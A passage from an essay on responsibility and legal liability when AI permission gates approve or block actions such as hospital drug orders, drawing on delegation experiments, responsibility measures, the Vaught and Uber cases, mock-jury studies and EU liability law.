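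Baum and colleagues also say that the person who set up the agent answers for poor instructions and for failing to review the results, while the provider answers if the agent does not follow reasonable instructions. For a gate, this would make the hospital answerable for a badly chosen threshold and the developer for software that failed to apply it. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm ("Responsibility is not a pie"), so naming the developer does not reduce what the hospital owes the patient's family.

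This closes the accountability gaps better than the culpability gap. It does not settle who pays compensation, and an explanation may not satisfy people who want to see someone punished. In 2016 John Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish a wrongdoer but no suitable one exists. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) gives an example of what can follow. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

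### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher argued in 2022 that responsibility gaps can be good when they arise from tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may choose as well as anyone could and still suffer guilt and the anger of a bereaved family. If a machine makes the choice, nobody has to bear this, and Danaher thinks the relief is sometimes worth the loss of responsibility.

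This argument might apply to a gate that controls admission to the last intensive care bed. It is much weaker for a drug check or a payment block, because those decisions usually have a right answer, and someone who got it wrong could learn from the mistake. Even with the last bed, the hospital would have chosen the rule the gate applies. The gate could spare the doctor at the bedside, but the people who wrote the rule would still have to defend it. If they could not, the doctor's relief would come at the patients' expense, and those patients would have no one to complain to.

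### Crumple zones and buffers

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control. She called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples was the crew of Air France flight 447, who had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

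In 2006, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, described how a computer that stands between people and the consequences of their actions can act as a "moral buffer", making them feel less responsible. An operator can feel less responsible in this way and still be treated by others as Elish describes.

A permission gate can easily make people feel less responsible for an action while leaving them to take the blame for it. Suppose a doctor is unsure about a dose and submits the order partly to see whether the gate blocks it. The order passes, and the doctor feels that something else has checked the dose. The patient then bleeds. When the hospital examines the record, it finds the name of the doctor who placed the order but not of anyone responsible for the threshold that let it through. The doctor therefore takes the blame for an error that the hospital had encouraged its staff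 to expect the gate to catch.

The buffer and the crumple zone are worse together than either is alone, because the buffer makes errors more likely by leading people to check less, and the crumple zone removes the owner's reason to fix the gate. A hospital that can blame its doctors for false passes will tend to let too much through, like a bank that bears only a small part of a scam loss. One inexpensive remedy would be for each record to show who set the threshold, when they last changed it, and how many harmful orders they expected the gate to miss.

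The nearest person sometimes deserves much of the blame. The pilots at Warsaw could not override their braking lock, but they had chosen to continue the landing in too strong a tailwind, so the term "crumple zone" only partly fits them.

### An experiment with restricted choices

The experiment by Faas and colleagues is the closest to a permission gate, because a machine limited what people could do. In a simulation, 274 participants supervised a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. A safe action was available in each of the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I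 was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with one available action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four or six actions. The group with one action also made better decisions in the first nine situations, while the groups with two or four did no better than the group with six. Restricting choices therefore made people feel less responsible only when it also improved their performance.

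Participants who had a choice felt more responsible for the final crash, even though none of their options would have prevented it. A gate owner could exploit this by giving people a choice that doesn't affect the result, so that they feel responsible for it. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

The study's findings apply more directly to refusals than to approvals. A doctor whose order the gate refuses can usually choose another drug, which resembles having two or more actions left, so an ordinary refusal may not weaken the sense of responsibility much. The moral buffer at a gate would come mainly from approved orders, but the study did not test a machine that approves what someone has already chosen. The question about responsibility was also ambiguous, since participants could have taken it to mean cause or blame, and they faced no real consequences.

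### Experiments on delegation

Most other experiments concern delegation, in which a person hands a decision to someone or something else. A gate's owner delegates by giving software a checking job that a pharmacist might have done, while the initiator, the doctor, still decides on the drug. These experiments are therefore better evidence about owners than about initiators.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points. In the main version, one player could choose a fair division, with 5 points for each player, or an unfair one, with 9 each for that player and a second player and 1 each for the other two. The first player could also let the second player choose. One of the two players who would lose from the unfair division could then give up 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others.

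Players who chose the unfair division themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. Those who delegated to someone who chose it lost only 1.31, and the person they had delegated to lost 3.96. The two players' combined punishment was about 5 points in both cases, so delegation moved the blame without reducing it. Players who delegated also earned more, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for those who chose fairly themselves and 4.73 for those who chose unfairly. The share of players who delegated was 17 per cent when punishment was impossible and 56 per cent when it was possible.

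In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die that had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair division. Players who used the die lost 2.98 points if the result was unfair, compared with 4.64 if they had chosen it themselves. Nobody could punish the die, and the second player lost little in either case, so some of the blame disappeared. A learned gate is more like the die than the second player in that nobody can take anything away from it.

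Oexl and Grossman (2013) found something close to a moral crumple zone. People who acted selfishly through an intermediary received less punishment than those who did so directly. Intermediaries received more punishment when the other person left the choice to them than when that person chose an unfair outcome directly, even though the intermediaries could choose only between two unfair outcomes. If a hospital required a pharmacist to approve orders but did not allow refusals, the pharmacist would be in a similar position.

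Feier and colleagues compared delegating to people with delegating to machines. Participants solved logic puzzles, then decided whether their own score or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person for some participants and, for others, an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could then reward or punish the decision.

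When the result was bad, people who had delegated to a machine fared significantly better than those who had delegated to a person, but when it was good, the choice made no difference. Participants did not seem to expect this, since they delegated to machines about as often as to people. A hospital that replaces a pharmacist with software might likewise face less anger over the same mistakes, which could make software more attractive than its accuracy justifies. I infer this from small payments between strangers, and patients may judge a hospital more harshly.

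Delegation can also make people less honest. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in 2025, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could set a goal for a machine, anywhere between accuracy and profit, without explicitly telling it to lie, fewer than one in five chose full honesty. The study measured dishonesty rather than blame and did not include a gate, but a gate owner can give similarly vague instructions. For example, a bank can tell its developers to reduce fraud losses without saying whose honest payments it is willing to block.

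### How outsiders judge a person and a machine

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about a fictional AI that hacked bank accounts. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants gave the user an average blame score of 86.7 out of 100 and the AI 47.4. When the user told it only to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user scored 49.7 and the AI 73.7.

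A person who asks an AI gate for permission usually chooses both the goal and the means, like the user who asked for hacking. If these results carry over to gates, outsiders will mostly blame that person when the AI approves an action it should have blocked. But the AI in the story carried out the harmful act itself instead of approving someone else's, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

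In another of their experiments, participants also judged a developer to be an important cause, and they then saw the user as less of one. Apparently, people do to some extent assign less responsibility to one party when they assign more to another. Whether a doctor becomes a moral crumple zone may therefore depend on who appears in the account of the accident. A hospital report that mentions the doctor and "the system", but not the people who built and configured it, could lead readers to blame the doctor more.

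An experiment on advice suggests that the gate's decision also affects how harshly people judge the person who acts. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025) found that people punished selfish behaviour more harshly when it went against advice to be considerate, and more leniently when it followed selfish advice. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a person. If gates work the same way, a doctor who overrides a refusal and harms a patient will face more anger than one who harms a patient with an order the gate approved, even if both were equally careful.

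### Measuring the human share

Bartling and Fischbacher propose dividing responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. In their experiments, this measure predicted punishment better than theories based on fairness or intentions. Suppose 2 per cent of doctors' orders are harmful and the gate approves 10 per cent of those, so the initial probability that an order will be both harmful and approved is 0.2 per cent. Submitting a harmful order raises that probability to 10 per cent, and the gate's approval raises it to 100 per cent. If the gate counted as a player, the doctor would bear about 10 per cent of the responsibility and the gate about 90 per cent. But under their rule only people can be responsible, and chance does not reduce anyone's share, so the doctor bears all the responsibility if the gate counts as chance.

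Neither answer includes the hospital, which chose the gate. Someone has to decide which people and events to include before the calculation can begin, and that decision largely determines the result.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, take a different approach. They measure how much of the uncertainty about an outcome remains once the automation's part in it is known. Let $Z$ be the outcome, such as whether an order goes ahead, and let $Y$ stand for everything the automation measured, concluded and chose. The human share is

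$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

$H(Z)$ is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how hard the outcome is to predict. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when there are two equally likely outcomes. $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the average entropy that remains once $Y$ is known. The share is 0 when the automation fully determines the outcome and 1 when its behaviour gives no information about the outcome.

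If a gate passes 90 of every 100 orders and gives a soft stop on the other 10, and doctors override half of the stops, 95 orders go ahead and 5 do not. The entropy of this outcome is 0.286. Once the gate's verdict is known, the 90 passed orders are certain to go ahead, and each of the 10 stopped orders has an even chance. The remaining entropy is therefore 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, and the doctors' share is 0.10/0.286, or 35 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other override rates.

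| Stops that doctors override | Orders that go ahead, out of 100 | Doctors' causal share |
|---|---|---|
| None (hard stop) | 90 | 0% |
| 10% | 91 | 11% |
| 50% | 95 | 35% |
| 90% | 99 | 58% |

This example uses only the gate's verdict. If doctors override more often for older patients and the gate has read the patient's age, $Y$ predicts some of the overrides, so the doctors' share is smaller.

Douer and Meyer developed the measure to examine the common demand for a human in the loop. Their main example is a weapon system that classifies targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. If the machine is set up to serve the same aims as the operator and is more than twice as good at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent, because a rational operator would nearly always follow the machine. Giving someone the final decision therefore does not guarantee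 them much influence.

People sometimes defer to an automated system less than they should. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 students judge whether simulated factory items were defective, with help from a system that was sometimes wrong. For students with a difficult task and an accurate system, the model predicted a human share of responsibility of 12 per cent, but the actual share was 46 per cent. Their greater involvement led to worse decisions than if they had followed the system every time.

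### Why a small share can carry full blame

Suppose a doctor deliberately orders a fatal dose and a gate with a hard stop lets it through. The doctor's causal share is zero, because the gate determines whether each order goes ahead. But the doctor chose the dose knowing what it would do, and so is fully to blame for the death.

The measure misses this because it starts once the order exists, so it explains why some orders go ahead and others do not, but not why anyone wrote them. It is also an average over many orders, most of them harmless, while blame concerns what one person did on one occasion. The gate's 100 per cent share shows how much power the gate has over the result. That is a good reason to question the people who configured the gate, but it does not make the gate guilty.

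The measure is more useful for showing when a person's duties exceed their power. A hospital might make a pharmacist responsible for checking every order but allow so little time that the pharmacist nearly always accepts the gate's decision. If the pharmacist's share were close to zero, that would be good evidence, though not proof, that the hospital had created a crumple zone. A pharmacist who checked carefully and agreed with an excellent gate would also have a small share.

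A person can also have a large causal share in an outcome and bear no blame for it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds measures for judging a single past event. In its worked example, a warning system signals a problem. The warning alone would imply a 72 per cent chance that the problem is real, while the operator's own evidence alone would imply 1 per cent. Together they imply about 8 per cent. The operator ignores the warning, because doing so has an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for acting on it. The problem turns out to be real. The operator contributed 79 per cent of the information behind the decision, but the decision was still entirely reasonable.

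Their score for reasonableness compares the action a person took with the best one available:

$$\text{Reasonableness} = \frac{e^{U(\text{chosen})}}{e^{U(\text{best})}}$$

$U$ is the expected value of an action given what the person knew, and the best action scores 1. The score depends on the units used to measure value. An action that is worse than the best by 0.25 scores 0.78, but if the same values are written in units a tenth of the size, the difference becomes 2.5 and the score falls to 0.08. Reporting the expected values themselves is therefore safer.

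To judge an override in this way, an inquiry would need the gate's risk estimate and its reliability, as well as the doctor's own evidence. If the log records only "overridden" and a name, people could blame the person named without having any of this information.

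## Legal liability for gated actions

When a gated action injures someone, a court cannot hold the AI gate liable because it is not a legal person. An injured patient, for example, has to sue the doctor, the hospital or the software's maker, and has to prove different things against each.

### What a claimant must prove

Most claims against a doctor or hospital are for negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable damage. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the Learned Hand formula, a test for breach that US courts often use. Under this test, it is negligent to leave out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a hospital knows that its gate accepts mistyped body weights, and that a check on weights would cost $20,000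 a year and prevent one death every 100 years. If a court values a death at $5 million, the check prevents $50,000 of harm a year, so the hospital should have installed it.

Htin argues that the formula breaks down when an AI detects patterns that people cannot see, because no amount of effort would let a doctor verify its output. This is less of a problem for a gate's owner, who can measure how often the gate errs without understanding why.

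Doctors also have a professional duty to use the skill of a reasonably careful practitioner. Expert witnesses usually describe that standard to the court. A licensing board can punish a breach even if nobody sues.

Claims against the maker often rely on product liability. In the EU, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

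| What went wrong | Likely defendants | What is hardest to prove |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | Doctor, hospital, maker | That a careful doctor would have caught the danger, or that the gate was defective |
| False block | Hospital, maker | That the patient would have been fine if the order had gone through |
| Harm after an override | Doctor, hospital as employer | That the override was unreasonable given what the doctor knew |
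| Gate failure | Hospital, maker | That testing or a backup should have prevented the harm |

It is hard to prove that a false block caused harm, because courts usually ask whether the breach more likely than not caused it. Suppose an AI gate wrongly blocks a blood thinner for 1,000 patients, and 50 of them have a clot. If 20 of the 50 would have had a clot anyway, the block caused 60 per cent of the clots, and each of the 50 patients can argue that it probably caused theirs. If 30 would have had one anyway, the block caused only 40 per cent, and all 50 claims may fail even though it injured 20 people.

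### RaDonda Vaught and the medication cabinet

In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Her doctor ordered the sedative Versed to calm her before a scan, and a pharmacist approved the order within minutes. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* describes what happened next, based on a federal report.

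A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, was looking for the drug Versed and typed "VE" into a computerised drug-dispensing cabinet. The cabinet searched by generic name, and Versed's generic name is midazolam, so it found nothing. Vaught then used an override that opened a much wider range of drugs, typed "VE" again and took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

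Vaught missed several warnings. The screen showed that the drug was meant for urgent orders, and the vial was labeled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium is also a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but not the name on the front, injected the drug and left without monitoring Murphey. About half an hour later, a staff member found Murphey unresponsive, and she later died.

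Prosecutors treated the override as a basis for charging Vaught with reckless homicide, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. Recklessness means knowingly disregarding a serious risk, while criminal negligence means failing to notice a risk so obvious that missing it is a gross departure from ordinary care. Vaught's lawyer argued that she could not have disregarded the warnings recklessly if she believed she had the right drug. In March 2022 the jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult (KFF Health News, *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error*). She lost her licence and received three years' probation.

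The verdict does not establish that overriding a gate is a crime, since jurors also heard about the unread label and the unmonitored patient. The cabinet had in effect wrongly blocked a drug, because a pharmacist had already approved the one it failed to find. Using the override to get that drug was understandable, but injecting a drug without reading its name is much harder to defend.

### The hospital's part

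Vanderbilt had classed drugs like vecuronium as high-risk but had no specific precautions against removing them by override. Its drug administration policy did not specify how staff should monitor patients after giving a drug. A former Vanderbilt nurse testified for the prosecution that the cabinets were delaying all nurses in late 2017, and that nurses could use overrides to avoid the delays. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death.

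Vanderbilt did not report the error to regulators as the law required, and told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. It fired Vaught and reached a settlement that barred the family from discussing the death publicly. A state investigator testified that the health department believed the hospital bore "a heavy burden of responsibility". One of the department's lawyers said it did not discipline the hospital because doing so would have required gross negligence by the hospital.

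The error was also foreseeable to the companies that make such cabinets. KHN (now KFF Health News) identified seven other mix-ups in which staff had typed three letters or fewer. Grissinger's *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* counted 583 error reports involving overrides in Pennsylvania in 2013 and 2014, 449 of which mentioned dispensing cabinets. These figures would help a claimant prove that a maker or hospital should have known of the danger, though they do not show how often overrides go wrong.

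Omnicell, one of the two largest makers, added a five-letter search in 2020, but hospitals have to opt in, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. BD, the other, made five letters standard in 2022. If a similar mix-up happened on an Omnicell cabinet today, a claimant could argue that the hospital should have turned the feature on and that Omnicell should have made it the default.

### The driver of Uber's test car

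A self-driving Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was prosecuted. Her job was to supervise the car's system and take over if it failed, whereas a permission gate has the AI supervise a person. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone and started steering 0.02 seconds before the impact.

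At 45 miles an hour the car covers about 113 m in 5.6 seconds, and an alert driver needs roughly 60 m to react and stop. So Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash if she had been watching and had seen Herzberg when the system detected her. But Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the driver instead. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works.

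Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family. The case is a common example of a moral crumple zone, and Vasquez, like Vaught, was the only person convicted of a crime in the case. But both had made serious mistakes of their own, so neither case shows how a court would treat someone who used a badly designed system carefully.

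### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Few disputes about medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented cases in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for a missed brain bleed:

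| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants saw how often its all-clear results were wrong | About 33% |

An AI that also missed the bleed gave the radiologist little protection, and the difference between 50 and 56 per cent could be due to chance. Disagreeing with an AI that was right made the radiologist's position much worse. If jurors treat gates the same way, a doctor who overrides a correct warning will be more likely to be found liable than one whose gate gave no warning.

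*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up with 282 participants in which the AI correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist saw no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The patient's injury was the same in both versions, so jurors seem to give credit for forming an independent opinion first. At a permission gate, the doctor's original order could serve as evidence of such an opinion.

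Another pair of experiments is closer to the case of a person overriding a gate. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), participants read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give either a standard or an unusually high dose of a cancer drug. The patient was harmed, and participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. A gate that refuses an unusual dose in effect recommends the standard one. Doctors who followed advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77, and those who gave the high dose against that advice scored 3.87, the lowest rating of any group.

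Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with Americans in 2023 and found a much smaller gap, 5.45 against 4.74 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). German doctors, who advise courts as experts in such cases, gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. So lay jurors aren't the only people who penalize rejecting standard advice, although the penalty may be shrinking.

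Participants in these studies read short summaries and judged alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and discuss the case. They also considered only cases that ended in harm, and a doctor whose override saves a patient rarely ends up in court.

### Blame that the gate cannot bear

Some jurors may blame the AI itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 per cent of 199 Americans assigned some fault to the AI when allowed to. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. Part of the AI's share moved to the victim or the AI's user in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where the AI had received some blame, depending on the method of calculation. None of the scenarios involved a permission gate, but a patient and a doctor using such a gate could be in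 positions similar to those of the victim and the user.

Suppose a patient loses $100,000 and a juror at first assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the doctor, 30 per cent to the hospital and 30 per cent to the gate. The juror is then told that the gate cannot be at fault, and moves 20 of the gate's points to the doctor and 10 to the patient, who forgot to mention an allergy. Most US states would reduce the patient's compensation by 10 per cent, to $90,000. The few that still follow the rule of contributory negligence would award nothing.

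The patient may not receive the whole $90,000 either. If each defendant owes only its own share and the doctor cannot pay, the patient receives only the hospital's $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect all $90,000 from the hospital, which can then try to recover the doctor's share. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for people and companies that deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Their participants rarely changed how they divided the fault after learning how it would affect compensation, which suggests that jurors would not distort their findings to get around the rule.

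### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Under the directive, software, including AI, counts as a product, and its developer counts as a manufacturer.

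A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If its purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to do so. A false pass could therefore be strong evidence of a defect, even though every learned gate makes some false passes. The maker would presumably reply that people are not entitled to expect a gate that never errs.

Courts can order makers to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if a maker refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts must also presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. A patient can therefore win without explaining how a neural network works. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

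The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A shopkeeper who loses a sale because a bank wrongly blocks a payment cannot claim under it. It also rarely applies to a hospital that sets a bad threshold on sound software, because the hospital is usually not the manufacturer.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove negligence claims involving AI, including claims against the organisations that use it. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. By October 2026 members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). For now, claims against gate owners depend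 mostly on each country's negligence law.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A block that nobody could override would probably break this rule. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rule to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but excludes financial fraud detection, so the rule does not cover most payment blocks.

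Data protection law already applies to some gates. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but the person can then usually demand human review and contest the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. It left the German courts to decide whether an exception applied.

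The maker of a fraud model could be in the same position if a bank blocks payments based almost entirely on the model's scores and the block significantly affects the customer. Freezing a salary account probably has a significant effect, but declining a card at a café probably does not. Having an employee approve every refusal would not help the bank much. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated when the people making it rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

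### Forms of human involvement

Laws that require human oversight rarely specify what the person must be able to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements of human oversight using computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can calculate. It treats the person as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can consult while it runs.

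In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the program but cannot otherwise change its result. In endpoint action, the person answers one question that matters, and the answer is the final result. In involved interaction, the person answers several such questions, and the program continues after each answer. A question matters only if different answers can lead to different results, so clicking "OK" twenty times would still be trivial monitoring.

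A permission gate reverses the roles, but this distinction between kinds of involvement still helps with referrals. A pharmacist who can only cancel an order does trivial monitoring, while one who chooses between two doses performs an endpoint action. When a doctor and a language model revise an order together over several rounds, that is an involved interaction.

Chiodo and colleagues think the law should encourage involved interaction, because the person can see more of the reasoning and correct it. They also argue that, unavoidably, the more often person and machine influence each other, the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused the harm. A log of every draft would help by showing who introduced a wrong dose, but it could not show what the doctor would have ordered without the earlier suggestions.

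For such cases they point to British claims over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Victims had often worked for several negligent employers and could not prove whose asbestos had made them ill. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover full compensation from any one of the employers. The same choice arises with gates, where proportional shares are fairer to a hospital that contributed little, but full liability is safer for a patient who might otherwise have to pursue a bankrupt software company.

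### Why makers warn too much

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues argued in 2011 that fear of lawsuits makes the makers of prescribing software reluctant to remove warnings, even though too many warnings cause alert fatigue. There is little direct evidence of how much this fear affects design, but the incentive is easy to calculate.

The gate described earlier detects 60 per cent of harmful orders, and doctors heed 40 per cent of its correct warnings. A more cautious version detects 95 per cent, but doctors heed only 10 per cent of its correct warnings. The table shows what happens to 100 harmful orders.

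| Version | Prevented | Harm without a warning | Harm after an ignored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alerts | 24 | 40 | 36 |
| More alerts | 9.5 | 5 | 85.5 |

Patients are better off with fewer alerts. But if courts hold the maker liable only when no warning appeared, adding alerts reduces the maker's cases from 40 to 5. Doctors' cases rise from 36 to 85.5, and the mock-jury studies suggest that jurors would judge the doctors harshly. The maker would prefer fewer alerts only if an ignored warning cost it at least 71 per cent as much as a missing one.

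Doctors can respond defensively too, by obeying warnings they think are wrong. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then have unnecessary tests, which raise healthcare costs for everyone.

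### Proposed remedies

Better logs are the easiest remedy to defend. If a log included the alert's past error rate, a doctor could show that 97 of every 100 similar warnings had been false. In Bernstein's experiment, information about error rates made jurors more sympathetic to the radiologist. But staff may be less open about mistakes if prosecutors can use what they say. After Vaught's conviction, the American Nurses Association warned of "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes".

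A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Texas has one for AI developers who follow a recognised risk-management framework, according to Htin. A similar rule could protect a doctor who overrides a gate and records a specific reason based on what they know about the patient. It would have to exclude stock phrases. Otherwise, it would also protect prescribers who pick a meaningless reason, as some in Alabama did. It should also protect only the decision to override, not carelessness afterwards. Such a rule might have excused Vaught's use of the override, but not her failure to read the label.

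Kentucky went further in 2024 with a law giving health workers immunity from criminal prosecution for mistakes at work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary*, 2026). The immunity does not cover gross negligence, so it might not have protected Vaught. Patients can still sue, so the law is a reasonable way to encourage honesty without denying them compensation.

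Making whoever sets the threshold liable would put the cost on the party that can change the threshold. For a hospital's gate, that is usually the hospital, or the maker if the hospital cannot adjust the setting. The rule would work badly if it covered only false passes, because that party could then avoid liability by refusing almost everything. British banks already have this incentive with scam payments.

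False blocks would therefore need a different standard of proof. In the earlier example, a hospital whose gate caused 40 per cent of 50 clots would pay nothing under the usual test. If it paid each patient 40 per cent of their loss, it would pay as much as 20 full claims, which matches the harm it caused. This would require changing the law in England, where the House of Lords refused in 2005 to award damages for a lost chance of recovery in a medical case. It would also require reliable estimates of how many patients would have been injured anyway, which a hospital can produce only if it follows up the patients whose orders its gate blocked.
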